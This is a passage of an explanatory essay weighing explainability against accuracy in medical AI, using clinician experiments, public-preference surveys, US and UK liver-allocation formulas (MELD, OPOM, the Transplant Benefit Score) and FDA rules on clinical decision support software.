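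### Explanations that a doctor can check

Explanations seem to help most when they point to something the doctor can check. In the medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the AI's prediction with a heat map had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the prediction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of diseased and healthy patients whom the radiologists classified correctly. Both groups found 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms.

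A heat map suits this task because a lesion has a location. If the AI marks a patch of lung, the radiologist can look there and see whether it contains a lesion or something else, such as a blood vessel. In Jabbour's experiment, the clinicians had to work out why the patient could not breathe, which they could not determine from a location alone.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit when radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch errors there, but not check how the AI got from the lesions to a stage.

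Even on visual tasks, an explanation may improve accuracy little beyond what the prediction alone achieves. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. All the surgeons went through the three stages in the same order, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

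*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect AI recommendations, which is the best kind of test. Clinicians given explanations did better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review also lists this study among three in which clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much or showed related biases.

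Experience probably helps doctors check AI advice, though the evidence isn't consistent. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations led lay people to defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. But being a doctor is not enough. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

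Doctors can also improve on bad advice that comes without elaborate reasoning. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians advice from an AI system on six complicated sepsis decisions. The system generally improved on doctors' decisions in past records, but did much worse in complicated cases like these. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the simple recommendation worked better because it prompted physicians to reconsider the case.

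### What the public chooses

Patients have a different interest in explanations, because they usually won't check the model themselves. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) studied two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 members for each jury to resemble the English population, and each jury met for five days to hear experts and discuss the issue.

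The jurors considered three automated systems. System A followed rules and could explain itself fully, but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and could give a partial explanation, showing which facts mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and could explain almost nothing. The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. The jurors voted on which system to use in four settings:

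| Setting | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors chose accuracy in health care because they thought it would save lives and prevent wasted kidneys. One group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations partly so that people could act on them. A rejected applicant who learns the reason can prepare better for the next job, but a stroke patient gains much less from knowing how the computer analyzed the scan. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in health care.

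The choice of witnesses may have widened the difference. In the health care sessions, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other sessions, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems but not be subject to them.

A Danish conjoint survey seems to show the reverse. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 people to choose repeatedly between imaginary medical AI systems that differed in six ways, and inferred from the choices how much each feature mattered. Explanation accounted for 27.3% of the total weight and performance for 6.6%. Having a doctor responsible for the final decision mattered most, at 46.8%.

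These weights are larger for features whose best and worst options are far apart. In the Danish survey, explanations ranged from as good as a doctor's to none at all, but performance ranged only from "equally good" as a doctor's to "significantly better". Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a system worse than a doctor would probably have changed the weight of performance.

The scores behind the weights allow a closer comparison with the juries. Each version of a feature has a score, and adding the scores shows how attractive a system is if everything else is equal:

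| System | Explanation | Performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained as well as a doctor's decision, and equally good | 1.106 | −0.319 | 0.787 |
| Explained less well than a doctor's decision, and equally good | −0.270 | −0.319 | −0.589 |
| Unexplained, and significantly better | −0.836 | 0.267 | −0.569 |

The second and third rows resemble the juries' systems B and C, and the Danes scored them almost equally. They strongly preferred the system in the first row. The juries could not choose such a system, because their fully explained system was worse than a human expert. By the standard formula for turning such scores into choices, about four in five Danes would prefer the first system to the third. This estimate is rough because it treats everyone as an average respondent.

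So the results are closer than they look from the figures of 27.3% and 6.6%, but they still conflict. The Danes would have split about evenly between systems like B and C, but at least 31 of the 36 jurors chose C for health care. The jurors had spent days discussing what an error could do to a patient. The Danes answered an online questionnaire that didn't specify how much better "significantly better" was. Either the jurors' discussions or the questionnaire's wording could account for much of the remaining difference.

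Skin patients gave explainability and diagnostic accuracy more similar weights. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports a conjoint survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability had a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, 29.5% to 16.0%. In the same study, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions.

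Hekler and Buettner also describe a survey by Benda and colleagues, in which 57.8% of people were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was more than 98% accurate, and 76.6% were uncomfortable with one that was 90% accurate. Hekler and Buettner take this as evidence that patients put explanations ahead of accuracy, but greater accuracy made people more comfortable, and someone uncomfortable with an opaque system might still choose it over a less accurate one. Van der Veer and colleagues make a similar point about the physicians in Diprose's survey, who never had to give up any accuracy to get an explanation.

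Patients also may not want an account of how a model works. The jurors thought doctors should be the ones to tell patients about a kidney match and answer their questions, even if the system gave little explanation. Grote likewise argues that patients should learn in general terms what a system does, from a consent form or their doctor, because interpreting charts and statistics would be too demanding for them.

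### Is tested accuracy enough?

The jurors' priority is right if models should face the same test as drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, as Alex John London argued in a 2019 article. One of his examples is aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it exposes its patients to extra mistakes. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for those mistakes.

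Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that always putting accuracy first could also be a lethal prejudice, because patients benefit from a model only through what doctors do with it. Doctors may ignore advice they cannot understand, or follow it when they should not. Some may not need the most accurate model, such as a pathologist who only wants the software to point out areas worth a second look. They also cite Rudin's argument that a legible model can often be just as accurate.

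A less accurate model could lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors are right 75% of the time on their own. An opaque model is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it only half the time, so they are right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5% of the time. A legible model is right 87% of the time and doctors follow it 90% of the time, so they are right 0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 75% = 85.8% of the time. The example assumes that doctors follow good and bad advice equally often.

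The experiments support Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's general point that we cannot tell from a model's accuracy how well doctors will do with it. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot outperformed physicians on a diagnostic task, but giving physicians the chatbot did not improve their performance. In Sivaraman's experiment, physicians did much better than the advice they received. London's standard is compatible with both results if hospitals test doctors and models together. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, takes roughly this view. It bases trust mainly on performance and considers better outcomes or decisions in real use the most convincing evidence.

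The idea that doctors would make better use of a model they understood has less support. In Nagendran's study, doctors followed the AI about as closely without an explanation as with one. In Jabbour's study, unexplained advice strongly influenced clinicians, even when it was wrong. The Boston doctors described earlier mostly ignored Goldman's chest pain tree, although they could have read it on one page. None of the experiments above tested the idea directly by giving some doctors a legible model and others a more accurate opaque one, then comparing what happened to their patients.

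In a 2021 article on the "false hope" of explainable AI, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that doctors need protection from bad models but doubt that after-the-fact explanations provide it. A heat map may mark part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to the shape of a shadow, its brightness or something irrelevant. The doctor has to supply the reason, and will tend to assume that the model relied on the same feature a doctor would have. Ghassemi and her colleagues think explanations can help developers look for faults in a model, but would rely on thorough testing to protect individual patients.

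Babic and colleagues, also writing in 2021, share Rudin's objection that such explanations only approximate the original model. They worry that a doctor who reads one may feel they understand the model when they have only seen a plausible story about it. Two very similar patients can also get different explanations.

Jabbour's results fit these warnings well, since clinicians followed the biased model even when its heat maps highlighted the bones. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs (the correlation was only 0.09). But Nagendran's explanations did not appear to give doctors any extra reassurance, and the radiologists looking for lung lesions did better with heat maps. So the warnings are strongest for explanations that a doctor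 cannot check against the patient or the scan.

Babic and colleagues see a place for models that are legible from the start, especially when a model helps decide which patients get scarce treatment. They argue that a fair procedure should use facts that make medical sense, and that people need to be able to see that it does. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry were less concerned about this. When the scarce treatment was a donor kidney, 33 of the 36 voted for the system that could provide almost no explanation.

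## Simple and complex formulas for sharing out donor livers

The jurors were voting on an imaginary kidney system, so none of them risked missing out on a transplant. The United States and Britain have faced the same choice in allocating real donor livers. The United States still ranks most patients by a formula that fits on a few lines, although its allocation body has considered machine-learning models that seemed more accurate. Britain adopted a complex formula in 2018, and a national review has since recommended a simpler approach.

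### What the losers are owed

Doctors use most risk scores to help them decide about one patient, and they can overrule the score. They have less room to do so when a score ranks a waiting list, because moving one patient up moves another down. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* (Borakati, Agilinko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12.4% of the candidates who left the American liver list in 2024 had died or become too ill for a transplant. A patient who loses a place can fairly ask why someone else was ranked ahead. Saying that the model is right on average is a poor answer if it used a fact that should not count, or got this patient wrong.

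Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, use this to argue against Alex John London's view that tested accuracy is enough. Accuracy helps make an allocation fair in its results, by getting as much life as possible from each organ. A fair procedure also needs somebody to check that irrelevant facts are not affecting the ranking, to give patients the reasons for it, and to answer for mistakes. Deleting an irrelevant fact, such as a patient's address, is not enough, because a neural network can partly reconstruct it from other data. Rueda and colleagues are less concerned about opaque models that only decide who goes first when everyone will eventually be treated, but some people who need a liver never receive one.

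One difficulty with this argument is that a more accurate ranking may save more lives, and the people it would save have a claim too. The British public seems to favour accuracy. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, asked 172 laypeople to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. Accuracy, impartiality and consistency all got more points than interpretability. About 69% found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, and only 10.5% said it would make them less likely to donate their own organs. But this was a small online sample, and people waiting for a liver may answer differently.

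### The MELD formula

Until 2002, American doctors ranked patients partly by time on the waiting list and partly by the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which anyone could work out by adding up 1 to 3 points for each of five signs. But two of the signs, fluid in the abdomen and confusion, depend on a doctor's judgement, and a doctor who wanted a patient to move up could score them generously.

The replacement was the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which researchers had developed to predict deaths after a procedure that reroutes blood through the liver. It uses three blood tests: bilirubin, a waste product that a failing liver does not clear; INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots; and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail.

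MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A patient with a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL has a score of 4.15 + 4.54 + 1.74 + 6.43 = 16.9, which rounds to 17 on a scale from 6 to 40. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of a test result adds a fixed number of points, about 2.6 for bilirubin and 7.8 for INR. A doctor can therefore tell a patient roughly what would move them up the list.

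The United States replaced a score that people could add in their heads with MELD, which needs a calculator. MELD uses laboratory values that are harder to manipulate, and it is more accurate. When Wiesner and colleagues tested both scores on people on the waiting list in 2003, MELD had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the points score.

A later version added blood sodium. The current one, MELD 3.0, came into use in July 2023 and also adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and the patient's sex. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, give the formula:

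MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

If the patient above has a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 3.0, the score is 20 for a man and 22 for a woman. The extra points correct an unfairness in earlier versions, which underrated how ill women were because creatinine comes from muscle and women on average have less muscle. The new formula is harder to read because the effect of bilirubin now depends on sodium, but anyone can still check it line by line.

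The gain in accuracy was tiny. *MELD 3.0*, the 2021 paper by W. Ray Kim and colleagues that introduced the formula, reports a C-statistic (a close relative of the AUC) of 0.869, against 0.862 for the previous version. In a simulation of the waiting list, the new formula reduced deaths from 7,850 to 7,788. But among patients who had died, it moved a net 8.8% into a higher priority band, and women benefited most.

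### The more accurate rivals

The best-known rival, OPOM (Optimized Prediction of Mortality), dates from 2019. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues built it from decision trees that estimate a patient's risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant within three months. In their simulation, ranking patients by OPOM instead of MELD averted about 418 deaths a year. Dale and colleagues estimated, also by simulation, that MELD 3.0 would avert 20 or more deaths a year.

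Much of OPOM's reduction in waiting-list deaths probably came from how it ranked patients with liver cancer. These patients often have fairly good blood results, so MELD alone would leave them near the bottom of the list. American rules give most of them a fixed "exception" score instead. OPOM ranks them by their own predicted risk over three months, which is low for many of them, so more livers go to sicker people. But a cancer patient who waits may lose the chance of a transplant that would help, because the tumour grows too far, and a count of deaths on the waiting list does not capture all of that loss.

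Neural networks have scored highest. In *Use of neural network models to predict liver transplantation waitlist mortality*, Nagai and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 28 variables from American registry data. It had an AUC of 0.936 for death within 90 days and predicted 81% of the deaths, while MELD-based scores predicted 41%. The gap between those percentages is less impressive than it looks, because the share of deaths a model predicts depends on the cut-off its developers choose. Nagai and colleagues tested the network on a random fifth of the same registry, which is not external validation.

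Borakati and colleagues found 196 studies of AI in liver transplantation, of which only 27 included external validation. Three neural networks had AUCs 0.05 to 0.16 higher than MELD's, but their samples were small or nobody had validated them externally. At least one network has been tested more thoroughly. It was trained on the British registry and predicted 90-day deaths in Australia better than MELD-based scores did.

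The gap was much smaller for the models that reached the American allocation body. McDermott and Balfour (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*, report these figures for an updated OPOM and for DynaMELD, a neural network that also looks at how fast a patient's results are changing:

| Model | Patients | Model's accuracy | MELD's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
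| OPOM 2.0 | With a liver cancer exception | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| OPOM 2.0 | All other adults | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| DynaMELD | Adults | 0.818 | 0.795 |

The rows come from different patients and slightly different measures, so they can't show which of the two rivals is better.

### Why the United States kept MELD

Dale and colleagues say that MELD 3.0 won approval over OPOM because it was easier to verify, more general and easier to understand. They add that nobody outside OPOM's own team had validated OPOM. The allocation body's own documents make this a less clear example of medicine giving up accuracy for legibility.

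The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) approved MELD 3.0 in 2022. The OPTN proposal presented the change as a way to make allocation fairer and rank patients properly by urgency. Two years later, the liver committee was designing a new system that would add up points for urgency, blood type, distance and other factors, and it had to choose among MELD 3.0, OPOM and DynaMELD for the urgency points.

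The developers of all three models presented their work in April 2024, and members raised several concerns, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2024). The vice chair asked what an AUC difference of 0.02 meant for patients. Another member pointed out that OPOM's data left out people who got a transplant within 90 days, about half of all candidates. The presenters replied that including them gave similar results. Several members worried about manipulation, for example that DynaMELD's use of changing test results might falsely raise a score.

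Members also discussed legibility. OPOM's trees had a few hundred end points, so a doctor could trace one patient's path but could hardly read the whole model. In the original version, two patients with bilirubin levels of 2.0 and 2.2 might take different branches and get very different scores. The new version reduced these jumps by blending neighbouring branches and using many variables at each split, which made it fairer to borderline patients but probably harder to follow. One member said that patients' ability to understand the model mattered a great deal. Another said that all three models were complicated, including MELD. The chair thought that after-the-fact explanations of patients' scores could help with any of them.

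In May the committee chose MELD. According to the minutes from OPTN (2024), one member argued for OPOM and nearly everyone else who spoke preferred MELD. They said the other models were not much better, doctors and patients already knew MELD, and OPOM and DynaMELD had too little data on children. Most of all, they did not want to change the urgency score and the whole allocation system together, because if deaths then rose, nobody would know which change had caused it.

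McDermott and Balfour report that the patients on the committee cared most about ranking people correctly, and would accept a complex model if it put the sickest first. But the patients wanted specific test results that they could follow, so that they knew how their chances were changing.

Legibility helped MELD but does not seem to have been decisive. Lack of outside validation was a real problem, but the national transplant registry had offered to compare the models on the same patients if the committee thought any rival worth pursuing. The committee decided that none was, at least for now. Its main reasons were the small gain and the risk of making two changes at once, which make its inertia defensible.

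Committee members had ties to both sides. The chair, Scott Biggins, and another member, Allison Kwong, co-wrote the MELD 3.0 paper, and Shunji Nagai, who led the neural network study, was also on the committee in April. The committee planned to use machine learning to search thousands of possible policies for the best weights, but the resulting policy would still be a list of points that a patient could read.

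### Britain's Transplant Benefit Score

Britain used to offer livers by region, and doctors within each transplant centre chose the patient by need. Their guide was UKELD, a British cousin of MELD. On 20 March 2018, a national scheme replaced this for most livers from donors whose brains had died. For each of these livers, a computer now works out a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible adult on the list:

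score = predicted days alive in the next five years with this liver − predicted days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the offer. A patient predicted to live 1,600 days with the liver and 400 without it scores 1,200. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so, as the British Liver Trust explains, a patient's score is different for every liver. Patients therefore don't have the single number that the American patients had wanted to follow.

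MELD ranks patients only by their risk of dying soon. The British score was meant to avoid giving a scarce organ to someone who would not live long with it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the score's developers built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The developers then simulated allocation by each model alone and by the two together, using patients whose data had not been used to build either model, and the combination did best. After the scheme began, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients lived longer from the day they joined it.

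This is good evidence that the new scheme was better than the old one, but it can't show that the complex score was the reason, because Britain moved from regional to national sharing on the same day. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suspect that this move accounts for some of the improvement. They also point out that the half of the score that was supposed to be new barely distinguishes between patients. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the model predicts roughly four and a half years for nearly everyone. Patients' scores therefore differ mainly because of how soon they would die without a liver, which a simpler score could measure.

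### Cancer and age

For most of the new scheme's first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues, 2023), a letter to the *Lancet*, made the reason public. Adding cancer to a patient's details, with everything else unchanged, made the model predict that the patient would live longer without a transplant, which lowered the patient's priority. This is the same kind of error as the asthma rule, but this model was already being used to allocate organs.

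The scheme's own monitoring had shown that cancer patients were at a disadvantage, and NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the score in October 2022, before the letter appeared. By then the score had been in use for more than four years.

Age was the second problem. Researchers in Edinburgh ran the score on data from 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed. Older and younger patients were equally ill by UKELD, MELD and MELD 3.0, but their benefit scores were very different:

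| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

A 65-year-old's calculated gain from a new liver is almost twice a 35-year-old's because the score stops counting survival after five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The true gains are 32 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older one, but the score counts only two and four.

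The limit is only part of the explanation, because the model also predicts that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant, even when their blood results are the same. That may well be true, although the Edinburgh team warned that biases in the waiting-list data could distort the prediction. MELD leaves age out, and neither the American nor the continental European scheme favoured older patients in these data. The American committee had asked OPOM's developers to remove age from their model too. Age helps to predict death, so leaving it out may make a model less accurate, but the reason here would be fairness rather than legibility.

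### A regression that was hard to check

The Transplant Benefit Score had both faults even though it does not use a neural network. It comes from Cox regression, a standard statistical method in which every fact has a weight that a statistician can look up. But the score uses 28 facts, separate models for survival with and without a transplant, and different versions of those models for patients with and without cancer. Each weight could look sensible even when the comparison between two patients was wrong. Narayanan and colleagues think the cancer error went unnoticed for so long because it was not obvious from the weights, and that finding it required running simulated patients through the whole calculation.

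Outsiders could do that because Ewen Harrison, an Edinburgh surgeon who co-wrote the letter, had built a web page with his team that calculated the score. A 2023 *Financial Times* investigation described how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, came across the page. She had learned about the algorithm by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff told her she would not understand. By changing the entries on the web page, she could see how much her age counted against her.

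Narayanan and colleagues conclude that people can understand how such a system behaves without understanding how it works internally. This seems right, and FRAX's critics found the effect of race in the same way. But this approach depends on somebody building the calculator and thinking of the right patient to try.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year limit would undervalue the benefit to younger people. The group could see this from a plain statement of what the score was meant to predict, without knowing the weights. The makers had chosen five years because they had data for that long.

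### The defence and the review

Defenders of the score replied in the *Lancet* in July 2023. According to *From prediction to practice* (Zarrinpar and Orinion, 2026), the defenders noted that short-term deaths on the list had fallen before the pandemic and that scarcity makes some trade-offs unavoidable. A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay reports a further point, that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Another letter objected that MELD, which the critics preferred, also has a problem with cancer patients, since exception points may give them too much priority.

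The fall in deaths is the strongest part of this defence, and any replacement will have to match it. The argument about cancer is weaker, because the error was in the model of survival without a transplant, which predicted that cancer would help a patient survive. A high risk of the cancer returning would be a good reason for the other model to predict shorter survival after a transplant.

In April 2025, seven patient charities sent a joint response to the national review of Britain's scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) lists their requests, which included an independent review of the algorithm, a clear public account of how it works, another look at the weight it gives to age, and consideration of quality of life. They did not ask Britain to abandon formulas. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood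 and can mean years of severe illness on the waiting list. Some of these patients got a liver only because centres can still choose who receives organs from donors whose hearts have stopped, which gave doctors some room to help people whom the score had not prioritised.

The review's draft report, from September 2025, accepted much of this. PSC Support's response to the draft, *NLOS*, lists the main recommendations. Britain should move to a simpler score based on need, with additional measures that could include quality of life, and should not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients should have a way to appeal, and a public calculator should let them and their doctors work out their scores. The charity regards the calculator as essential to appeals, because patients can't challenge a score they haven't seen.

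It is unclear how much accuracy the simpler score would lose. It may be very little, if Narayanan and colleagues are right that the present score already mostly measures need. The review is now complete, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter about cancer.

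## What regulators require of legible and opaque software

The liver charities wanted patients to be able to check their own scores, but American law on medical software deals more with what doctors can check. If doctors can review the basis of a program's advice, its maker can often sell it without involving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA also authorises opaque models if their makers show that the models perform well enough. The European Union has no comparable exemption for reviewable software, and its AI Act will add requirements for medical devices from 2028.

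### The Cures Act exemption

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. In December 2016, Congress took some of it out of the legal definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, software must meet all four of the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
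2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and not to rely mainly on them.

The first criterion depends on the type of data the software analyzes, not on how readable the model is. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. ACI-TIPI, the chest pain formula built into the electrocardiograph, would fail this criterion because it took several of its seven inputs from the heart tracing.

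The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring a legible model, but the FDA recommends disclosing much less than a model's full workings. The maker should say which professionals and patients the software is for, list its inputs, and explain how to obtain them. It should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it, and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should flag relevant information that is missing or unexpected. The FDA recommends these disclosures however complex the software is, even if the method is a trade secret.

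A neural network could in principle meet these recommendations, because its maker can describe the training data and test results even if nobody can interpret the weights. The FDA adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software's logic applied to their patient. It does not say whether an after-the-fact explanation is enough, or how closely the explanation must match how the model actually works. So the exemption rewards companies for describing a model to doctors, which is easier than making the model legible.

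### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it indicates when the agency is likely to act. The 2022 version was strict about the third criterion. Because the law refers to "recommendations" in the plural, software generally had to offer a list of options to meet it. A program that gave one answer was a device, and so was a program that gave a patient's risk score for a specific disease, even if a doctor could read the whole formula. In practice, under a separate policy, the FDA did not regulate simple calculators that doctors routinely used, such as the Apgar score.

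In January 2026, the FDA kept its interpretation of the law but said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

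The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022, it excluded software for such decisions under the third criterion, a reading that critics said had no basis in the law. It now excludes the same software under the fourth, on the grounds that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which it says gets worse when they must act quickly.

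This change makes little practical difference, as Covington notes, but the new reasoning is better. A readable formula gives little protection if the doctor has no time to read it. The FDA has not said how urgent a decision must be, but its examples give some idea. The heart program, for instance, would be a device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

The 2022 guidance already included the account of inputs, data and validation. In 2026 the FDA put more emphasis on making that account usable, with the most important facts first and further detail available. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington did not consider it a fundamental change.

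### Three products and the four criteria

Consider a calculator for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the stroke score for patients with atrial fibrillation, a sepsis predictor whose maker keeps its workings secret, and a chatbot that answers doctors' questions and cites papers. The FDA has not ruled on these three hypothetical products, but its examples suggest how they would fare:

| Criterion | Stroke score | Secret sepsis predictor | Chatbot that cites papers |
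|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Fails if it analyses hourly readings | Meets it if it does not analyse scans |
| Uses medical information | Meets it | Fails if it analyses hourly readings | Meets it if its sources are reliable |
| Supports a professional's decision | Gives a single number, which the FDA now tolerates | Fails, because it raises an alarm | Meets it if it offers doctors options |
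| Professional can review the basis | Meets it with a short description | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Unclear |

The stroke score is the easiest case because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an anticoagulant usually has time to look at the items, and the maker can describe the score's origin and modest accuracy on one page. Other readable scores could still count as devices. The FDA treats a program as a device if it combines ECG findings from a report with blood tests to identify a possible heart attack. That would probably include software for some emergency chest pain scores, even if a nurse could calculate the same score on paper.

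The FDA lists software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, so publishing every weight of the sepsis predictor would not make it exempt. But the guidance does not stop hospitals from using such software before the FDA has reviewed it, and Epic's first sepsis model spread widely without FDA authorisation.

Another of the FDA's examples shows more clearly how withholding information can make a program a device. The program reads a patient's records after a routine mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its developer says it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and summarizes the program's performance. The decision isn't urgent, but the FDA still considers the program a device because doctors can't tell exactly which facts it uses, whether the training and test patients were properly separated, or which facts most influenced the advice.

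The maker could fix all of this without publishing the model. By the same reasoning, FRAX might qualify even though its weights are secret. Doctors know its inputs, researchers have described and tested it, and a decision about treating weak bones can wait a few days. So a model can be opaque in the sense used here and still satisfy a rule about independent review.

The chatbot is the hardest to classify. The nearest examples are two programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient. The cancer program is exempt because it explains how it chose the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises how strong each study is, and shows which ones best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it doesn't make the full reports available or show which studies match best.

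A chatbot could supply all the same material. But the cancer program bases its ranking on the studies, while a language model may have produced its answer mainly from patterns it learned in training and then found papers that seem to support it. In that case, a doctor who checks the papers would be checking a kind of after-the-fact explanation. Chanda's skin disease experiment suggests that cited sources can mislead doctors.

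A chatbot's users can also ask it about anything. A question about long-term blood pressure treatment might fall within the exemption, while a question about a patient having a stroke would not. If patients use the chatbot for medical recommendations, the exemption doesn't apply, because it covers only software for professionals. Covington notes that the FDA does not directly address medical chatbots for clinicians in either version of the guidance.

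### Authorisation without legibility

Software that fails these criteria can still be sold as a device. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. As evidence, the maker of an AI model typically compares its output with a reference, such as the final diagnosis or the opinion of several specialists, using patients who were not in the training data.

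The FDA does not require a legible model on any of these routes. By July 2025, its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, and it has grown since. About three-quarters were for radiology, where software usually has to analyse an image, so their makers couldn't have avoided device regulation by choosing a more legible model.

This is close to Alex John London's proposal to judge models as doctors judge drugs, but the tests are often weaker than those for a drug. A company can show that its software is equivalent to an older product without showing that patients do better when doctors use the software. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that makers of AI devices include a model card, a short summary of what the model is for, how it performs and where it may fail. A model card can help a hospital choose software, but it does not let a doctor trace how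 the model reached a prediction.

### The American disclosure rule

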